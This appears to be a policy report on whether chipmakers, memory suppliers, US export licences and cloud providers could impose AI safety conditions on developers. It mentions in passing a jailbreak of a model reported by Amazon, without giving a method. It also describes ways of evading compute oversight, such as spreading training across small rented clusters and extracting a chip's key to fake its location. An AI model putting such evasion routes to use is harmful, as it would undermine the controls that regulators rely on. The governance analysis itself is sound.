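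Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. The bill would give the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. Meanwhile, American diplomats would press allies to stop selling the listed equipment anywhere in China, and to stop supplying or servicing tools at the listed factories. The sponsors' summary, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, names five Chinese companies whose factories would all be covered, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT.

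After 150 days, officials would have to certify for each allied country either that it had adopted matching controls or that diplomacy had failed. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days (240 in total), if the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself, with authority over any foreign product containing any American content. It could lift the controls once the ally adopted equivalent rules, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

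The bill meets several of the conditions for turning control of an input into an enforceable demand. It specifies what the ally must do, sets a deadline, provides for a compliance check and removes the penalty if the ally complies. It would also bind future presidents, whereas a president can now relax export controls at will. But its demands are addressed to allied governments and concern sales to China, so a Chinese developer could not regain access to machines or chips by testing its models more carefully.

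Allies and American technology companies lobbied against the bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that a later version dropped some restrictions but kept the countrywide ban on immersion DUV machines. The White House still opposed the bill in August, along with two bills on AI chips, according to Semafor. Support in Congress grew in November after spying allegations connected with Nvidia. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson on a growing consensus for limits.

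By 4 December 2026 the MATCH Act was close to passing but not yet law. The day before, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed adding it to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The original MATCH Act required officials to refuse ASML permission to service restricted machines in China, but negotiators had softened it so that ASML could service them with American permission.

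### The Hague or Washington

The Dutch government objects mainly to American law reaching a Dutch company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, quotes the foreign ministry's view that such measures "are unacceptable between partners". According to Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill at the G20 summit in Miami in December. JP Morgan's analysts thought that, at worst, ASML could lose half of what it earns from servicing immersion machines in China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools sooner.

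Even so, the Netherlands has moved closer to Washington. In June 2026 Sjoerdsma went there to lobby against the bill and, while there, signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want to rely less on China for chips, minerals and AI equipment. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* describes the founding members' signatures as non-binding. The Dutch had taken part since December 2025 but waited for the EU to support it before signing. Sjoerdsma said on the visit that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable, according to van Gerven's *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (2026).

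The US government's legal power over ASML comes from the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad if they depend on American technology or software. An EUV machine does, because its light source comes from San Diego. If ASML defied the rule, the United States could fine it, seize its assets or cut off its American parts. The Netherlands has no comparable power over American firms. Casteels adds that ASML depends on American customers and components, while less than 1 per cent of its revenue in 2025 came from Europe.

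Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argue that if Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep machines out of China, Europe has some leverage too. European governments have resisted Washington before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time, because Europeans saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas the MATCH Act mostly threatens the income of a few companies.

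The US government can use the foreign direct product rule to stop ASML from shipping a machine, but not to make it ship one. EU law lets member states control exports on grounds of public security, so the Dutch government could in principle require a licence for machines bound for Taiwan or the United States and attach an AI safety condition to it. The US government could not override a Dutch refusal to grant the licence. It could retaliate, but cutting off the light sources made in San Diego would deprive American chipmakers of the same machines, so it would more likely use tariffs or restrict access to American processors and cloud services.

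The Dutch government therefore has the right to refuse but has given little sign that it would accept the consequences. In the dispute over the MATCH Act, with the income of the country's most valuable company at stake, it sent a minister to lobby and did not threaten to withhold machines from anyone. If it held back then, it is unlikely to confront the US government over the safety testing of American AI models. The US itself would be in a stronger position to use ASML this way, but it has less need to, because it can regulate American developers directly.

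### PauseAI's demand

On 13 December 2025, about 25 people protested in Amsterdam against ASML's role in the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The organiser, PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to that race, wanted the Dutch government to restrict whom ASML can supply. Customers would have to sign a binding commitment to a moratorium on superintelligence, submit to verification by an independent commission, and require the same of their own business customers. PauseAI pointed out that ASML already refuses some buyers on national security grounds. Neither ASML nor the Dutch government has adopted the proposal.

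The third requirement matters most because ASML does not sell to AI developers. Its largest customer is TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC trains no frontier models, so it could promise not to build superintelligence without giving anything up. Imposing the promise on Nvidia, one of its most important customers, would be harder. ASML could pressure TSMC to do this, since TSMC cannot buy EUV machines elsewhere. But TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has unless ASML also stopped servicing them, which would halt the production of chips for phones and hospital scanners too.

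If TSMC, Samsung and Intel all accepted the condition, Nvidia would have no other advanced factory to turn to and would have to impose the moratorium on the cloud companies and server makers that buy its chips, some of which resell them. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some foreign data-centre customers to install software that can track processors for US government audits, so checking where chips are may be feasible. The software would not show whether a chip was training a superintelligent model or screening for new drugs. Google is an easier case because it designs its own AI chips and trains frontier models, so TSMC could put the condition to the developer directly.

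The last sale is from the cloud company to the developer. At this stage somebody has to find out what the developer is training, but the cloud company can see little more than how much computing power the developer uses. PauseAI proposes that the independent commission inspect developers on behalf of all the suppliers, much as the IAEA does for nuclear exporters. But the IAEA had existed for decades and already had inspectors and agreed methods when the exporters made its full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. No such commission exists for AI, and neither does the moratorium that customers would have to sign.

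The condition would also cover less of the computing power after each sale. If each of the four sellers applied it properly to 90 per cent of what it sold, only 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of the computing power would reach developers with the condition intact, and a developer determined to avoid it would look for the rest. The Bangladesh Accord's requirements only had to pass from a brand to the factory that sewed its shirts, and the Accord had inspectors at the factory, where the danger was.

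PauseAI's plan would work better as one part of a treaty, because ASML would otherwise have no agreed rule to enforce. Governments that had already agreed on a moratorium and created an inspectorate could have ASML deny new machines to chipmakers in countries that didn't join.

### How long a halt would take to work

Even if ASML stopped selling machines altogether, developers would feel the effect slowly. A rough calculation of its size can start from the growth in AI chip sales. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024.

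Call the computing power sold in the latest quarter s. Nine months is three quarters, so each quarter's sales are 2^(1/3), or 1.26, times those of the quarter before. If sales have always grown at this pace and nobody has retired any chips, the world's stock is

s + s/1.26 + s/1.26² + … = s × 1.26/0.26 ≈ 4.85s.

Now suppose that factories receive no new machines and sales stay flat at s per quarter. After a year the stock is 4.85s + 4s = 8.85s, which is 1.8 times what it was. With normal growth it would have been 2^(12/9), or 2.52, times larger:

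4.85s × 2.52 ≈ 12.2s.

A year without new machines therefore leaves the stock at 8.85s instead of 12.2s, about 28 per cent smaller. The stock would have reached 8.85s about four months earlier on the normal path. The gap then widens quickly, and by the end of a second year the stock would be 12.85s instead of 30.8s, or 58 per cent smaller.

The first-year figure is probably too high. Designers would keep improving chips, so each wafer would carry more computing power even if factories did not increase wafer output. If better designs added 30 per cent a year, the stock would be about 22 per cent smaller after one year. Chipmakers could also give AI some of the capacity they now use for phones and laptops. They would still be bringing recently delivered machines into use when the halt began.

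Withdrawing service would have a larger effect. If the machines failed steadily, as some experts expect those in China to, and sales fell to 0.75s, 0.5s, 0.25s and then zero over four quarters, the stock would reach 6.35s. That is about half of what it would have been with normal growth, but still 31 per cent more than when ASML withdrew service.

Developers would also keep getting more out of their existing chips. If the computing power needed for a given result falls three-fold each year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites, better algorithms would make up for a 28 per cent shortfall in three or four months. The shortage would affect all developers at once, so none would fall behind its rivals, and each would find the shortage easier to accept. No developer could end it by improving its own safety practices.

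### High-bandwidth memory

AI processors also depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which thousands of tiny vertical wires connect eight or more stacked chips. Three companies make HBM. SK Hynix, the market leader, and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American.

A chip designer cannot switch quickly between the three memory suppliers because it has to test each company's memory with its own processor first. Samsung spent more than a year trying to get one generation of its high-bandwidth memory through Nvidia's tests, and succeeded only in September 2025.

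The United States has restricted China's access to memory, as it has with lithography machines. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. The rule covered every type of HBM then in production, including memory made in South Korea if it depended on American technology. Reuters had reported in August 2024 that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in anticipation of controls, and that China had provided about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The controls still hurt China, since its negotiators asked Washington to relax them during trade talks in 2025, according to the Financial Times.

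China is also developing its own HBM. CXMT has been working on HBM3, a generation that SK Hynix began to mass-produce in 2022, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next AI chip would use HBM of its own design. The EUV ban is less of an obstacle to making HBM than to making processors. Micron made one recent generation of HBM without any EUV machines, so a company with enough immersion DUV machines and time might do the same. This helps explain why CXMT is among the companies that the MATCH Act's sponsors want to cut off from foreign tools.

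For American developers, the problem in 2026 has been a memory shortage. SK Hynix told investors in October 2025 that it had already sold all its 2026 memory output, and Micron said that December that it had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply of HBM. Large buyers responded by going directly to the memory makers. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data centres, targeting up to 900,000 wafers a month. Amazon was negotiating with the same two firms over memory for its next AI chip in early December 2026, according to a headline on the site that published Faisal's report.

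These deals put a memory maker closer to a frontier developer than ASML has ever been. OpenAI has letters of intent with two of the three companies that make HBM, without Nvidia or a cloud company in between. As with cloud computing, a supplier also loses less by refusing a customer during a shortage. A supplier might therefore have asked, while negotiating, for something like an outside audit of OpenAI's safety testing. Once it signs a long contract, it largely gives up the right to refuse.

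There is no public record of SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron or the South Korean government attaching an AI safety condition to a memory sale. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce their risks, but it applies to those who offer AI in South Korea and is not tied to memory exports.

The memory makers have commercial reasons not to ask for safety conditions. If SK Hynix imposed one, the developer would take its next order to Samsung or Micron. A shortage protects SK Hynix from that loss for now, but the shortage will end. SK Hynix and Samsung also need American permission to bring equipment into their factories in China. The Senate's version of the MATCH Act would exempt existing foreign-owned plants there from its countrywide controls. That exemption is worth a great deal to both companies, and Congress could take it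 away.

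## AI chips and US export controls

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, is an American company, so the US government can decide which foreign buyers get them. Since 2022 it has used this power mainly to keep advanced chips from China. It has also allowed some sales on detailed conditions covering who may use the chips, how well the buyer guards them and how much money the government receives. The records of these licences are the best place to check whether any supplier has required better safety practices in exchange for chips.

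### How a chip licence works

An export licence is permission from BIS to send particular goods to a particular buyer. Whether an exporter needs one depends on how its product is classified on a list of controlled goods, where the product is going, who will use it and for what. The exporter applies to BIS, and officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments can also review the application. For some exports, published rules set a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. For others, the rules call for case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application on its merits. They can also approve a sale with conditions. Similar rules cover resale from one foreign country to another.

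For AI chips, most limits depend on total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

A chip that works half as fast on numbers twice as long gets the same score.

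### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the controls on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Their stated purpose was to hold back China's "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", intelligence gathering and surveillance (quoted in Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026).

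The first version of the controls restricted chips that had both high processing performance and fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link-speed criterion, so that any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370 but faster memory than the H100. Since November 2023, BIS has also required a licence to supply restricted chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It repeated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

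In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, and embargoed countries such as China could buy almost none. Most other countries faced a default cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A data-centre operator could avoid the cap if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved it as trustworthy, which required meeting security standards for its buildings, networks and staff. This expanded a 2024 scheme in which BIS offered easier access to "trusted end users that meet certain prerequisites". The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control.

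An operator that wanted a large data centre in India or the Gulf would therefore have had a strong reason to improve its security. But the standards never took effect. Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, and trusted operators with the baseline security obligations from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May 2025, after protests from chip companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nobody found out whether operators would have met the standards or how well BIS would have checked.

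### Selling the H20 and H200 for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was well below the published limit. The Commerce Department can do this with an is-informed letter, a private letter telling one company that it needs a licence for named exports. By July the government had changed its mind. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, in return for 25 per cent.

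Lawyers questioned these payments because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. For the H200, the government used an import tariff instead. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and had to enter the United States for testing before going to China, so the government could collect 25 per cent when they arrived. The money gave the government a reason to approve more sales.

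The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review on 15 January 2026. It required exporters to certify that American customers would not wait longer for chips, and that the processing power sent to China would be at most half of what they had shipped to US customers in the same product. The buyer had to describe its physical security, keep out military users, and screen customers who used the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory also had to test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the exporter had stated.

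The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, so Tencent would have been more likely to get a licence for chips in Shanghai than for the same chips in Malaysia.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that applicants had asked to send. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) describes the source of these figures, records that a House committee released in November. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All three are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. It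 is unclear how many chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

### How smugglers move chips

Diversion means moving controlled goods to a forbidden user through false papers, resale or third countries. A common method is to use a straw buyer, a company that orders chips as if for itself and passes them on. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas described several such schemes in Operation Gatekeeper, which it announced on the same day that Trump approved H200 sales. In the announcement, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, the office still called exports of the H100 and H200 to China "strictly prohibited".

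In one part of the case, Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors allege that more than $50 million from China helped pay for the exports and that Hsu's group falsified the shipping papers.

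The rest was only an allegation when prosecutors announced it. They accuse Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, of working with straw buyers who said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Prosecutors say that another defendant, Benlin Yuan, agreed to tell the people inspecting the relabelled chips not to mention China, and discussed what story to give after American officials had detained a shipment.

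The Super Micro case is much larger but so far unproven. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. One of them, co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The accused allegedly filled warehouses with dummy servers so that inspectors would find the right number of machines. CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), an opinion article by the China analyst Jack Burnham, describes the fakes as a way to fool US authorities. If the charge is true, inspectors who only count machines can miss an entire diversion, and they would have to switch the machines on or check their serial numbers to detect it.

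Sellers' own checks sometimes work. In another case from March 2026, prosecutors allege that three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million in the name of buyers in Thailand. One of the men allegedly texted another, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Gerut reports that one company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and that a second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

### The amount smuggled and the cost of stopping it

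The best-known estimate, published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is about two-thirds of the number of chips in Colossus 1.

The criminal cases provide a rough check on this figure. The servers in the failed Thai order cost about $227,000 each. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 11,000 servers, or 88,000 chips at the usual eight per server. Prices vary and the charge is unproven, but a single scheme of that size would rule out the think tank's lower figures. Legal sales could still be much larger than smuggling, since BIS approved more than six times as many chips in six months as the median estimate for a year of smuggling.

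Burnham puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million in 2025. Nvidia's worldwide revenue in the fiscal year ending January 2026 was about $216 billion, almost 1,800 times as much. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce, according to Gerut.

BIS has had more success against established companies, which have known addresses and want to stay in business. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, which had shipped $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million, plus fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department. It admitted that employees had passed controlled technology to a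 Chinese university. Neither case involved finished AI chips, which smugglers can sell through shell companies.

### Megaspeed and rented computing power

A Chinese developer can also use chips in another country over the internet. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent H100s to a company in Beijing, even though shipping them to China required a licence.

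Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, did this kind of business from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month that Commerce agents and Singapore officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On 16 November 2026 the two departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", without accusing Megaspeed of a crime.

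Singapore had opened its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers in February 2025, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Police found no offence but warned Huang, and investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to her. The Justice Department's statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

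The case also exposed a dispute inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the US government had the right to refuse the sales and evidence of diversion, but was unwilling to risk a diplomatic conflict.

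### The November 2026 rule

The administration issued a rule on remote access the same day. Although the rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The rule's aim, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to deny companies from "countries of concern" the use of American chips to train advanced models.

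The central requirement applies anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. It also covers an operator that starts serving Chinese companies on this scale after it has received the chips. In H100s, the limit is

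12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

Barnett's low estimate for training a frontier model is 10,000 chips, so a Chinese developer could not rent enough in one place without a licence. It might try to rent 700 chips from each of fifteen unconnected operators. Training across distant sites is slower and harder, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections.

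A second rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips for any purpose to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, although the exporter must report the sale. The data-centre rule has a separate exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show a user, if the companies involved meet reporting and checking requirements.

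| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Both licence requirements take effect |
| 19 December 2026 | Grace period ends for qualifying shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit must have a licence |

An existing data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". BIS is using future supply as leverage, since the operator already has its chips but will want newer ones. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments could be contested, and the two BIS opinions on cloud computing would help an operator challenge them. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

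The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

### What the controls did to Chinese developers

Chinese developers have kept close to the frontier with fewer chips than their American rivals. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In November, a group of senators cited estimates that China as a whole was six to nine months behind. These figures do not measure how far behind Chinese developers would be if they had been able to buy chips freely since 2022.

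Supporters of the controls argue that companies would hardly have applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, and smugglers would not risk prison, if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful as American ones. A BIS official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money. Supporters see enforcement as the main weakness. Burnham wants stricter checks on domestic buyers, because current law stops chips from leaving the country but still lets a Chinese company buy them inside the United States.

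Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chip designers a protected market. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Huawei and others can now spend the money that Chinese customers used to pay Nvidia. Chinese developers have also learned to train good models on fewer chips, and they will keep that skill even if supplies improve.

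US export controls probably both keep China short of advanced chips and encourage Chinese firms to develop substitutes. The shortage matters now because Chinese factories cannot easily replace Nvidia's best chips without EUV machines, which they may lack until about 2030, but the new competitors will matter more later. Ending the controls might not stop the substitution, since Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 in 2025 even after Washington had allowed sales to resume.

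Neither side in this debate argues that the controls made Chinese developers test their models more carefully. The developers responded to the chip shortage by renting chips abroad, writing more efficient software and buying from Huawei. A shortage may also encourage them to publish their models' weights, since other people then supply the chips to run the models. Publishing the weights makes safeguards harder to maintain, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

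### Security conditions and safety conditions

No public chip licence or licensing rule has required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards to it or delay its release until it is safe. Individual licences are normally confidential, so officials may have attached such conditions privately, though there is no sign of this in the published rules.

US export controls do impose security conditions on data centres, such as guards, staff vetting, cybersecurity and lists of remote users. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions help with one safety practice, protecting a model's weights from theft. But a developer could meet all of them and still release a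 model that helps its users make biological weapons.

The January 2026 rule went a little further. If the buyer of H200s also rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop them from publishing the weights. It could matter to Alibaba, which rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. There is no public evidence that BIS has applied the condition in this way. The condition is meant to keep models from military users, and a developer that kept its weights private could comply without testing its models.

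The January rule also shows that BIS could practically write a more demanding condition. BIS imposed nine certifications and an independent laboratory test without first asking for public comment, because export-control law exempts it from that step. In principle, it could add a tenth certification stating that an independent laboratory had tested the buyer's latest model. A Chinese developer would then have to give an outside laboratory access to its most valuable product, and Beijing would probably forbid that if the laboratory were American.

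American developers, who train most of the leading models, are harder to influence through export licences. They can buy chips for data centres at home without a licence, and the November rule exempts American companies in the five added countries. A developer depends on a licence when it wants to use a data centre in the Gulf, as OpenAI plans to do in the United Arab Emirates. The government could make model testing a condition of that licence, but the developer could build in Texas instead. The condition would work only if the developer could not get enough electricity or money at home.

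### Chips that report their location or workload

Chips that reported their location would make many smuggling methods much harder. In the cheapest proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip answers using a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the challenge, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little because the network may be busy, so the system needs several dozen servers around the world.

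*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such a network would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the method as feasible in the near term. The method's main weakness is its reliance on a secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. A smuggler could then use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

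The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips, and could choose between location signals, inspections and company statements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that under the bill inspections need only be "periodic", which would let smugglers move chips back in time for a visit. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that the objection is sound.

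The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's promise on 30 November to require tracking software in some foreign data centres supports Foster's account. Like the MATCH Act, the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill in early December.

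Tracking can also cost Nvidia sales in China, because companies that expect the US government to track their chips have another reason to buy from Huawei. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions.

Enforcing a safety condition would require information about what the chip is doing, which is much harder to get. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who is trying to hide the training. Chips could also count their own operations or stop working when a licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another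 four years for enough chips in use to have them.

The most relevant idea for safety is a protected area inside the chip that runs only approved code and signs a record of what it ran. A developer could use it to prove that a model got a particular result on a particular safety test, without showing anyone the model. The tested model would also have to be the one the developer later releases, and Scher and Thiergart suggest checking this by comparing the code and weights in the protected area at testing and at release. They add that the tests are still immature, so even a perfect record might be weak evidence that the model is safe. Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the technology did not yet work across several chips at once, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands.

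## Cloud providers

A cloud provider already knows much of what chip-tracking software would report, including where its chips are, who rents them and how heavily they are used. It can also cut off a customer almost at once, whereas a halt to lithography sales would take a year or more to have much effect. Cloud companies have used this power against a social network and a military intelligence unit that broke their terms of service. Using it against a frontier developer would be harder, because the provider often owns part of the developer, competes with it, or both.

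### What a provider can see

Cloud providers keep records for billing and maintenance, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what those records could reveal about a customer. A provider that checks its largest customers carefully can establish who they are. It can probably also tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one for users, and estimate how many operations a training run has used.

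The estimate takes only simple arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. A customer that uses 30,000 of these chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, has done about

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government. A cloud provider could have worked out from its own records that a customer had to report a run.

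Until protected areas on chips work at this scale, a cloud provider can learn what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, only by looking at the customer's code and data, which customers expect it not to inspect. A provider can also test a developer's model from the outside, as any user can, and Amazon reported a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards) of Claude Fable 5.

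### Four jobs for providers

Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. As securers, they would guard buildings and networks to prevent the theft of model weights. The usual protections are probably good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against persistent, well-funded experts. As record keepers, they would store data on how much computing power each customer used, which would help investigators trace a model after an accident.

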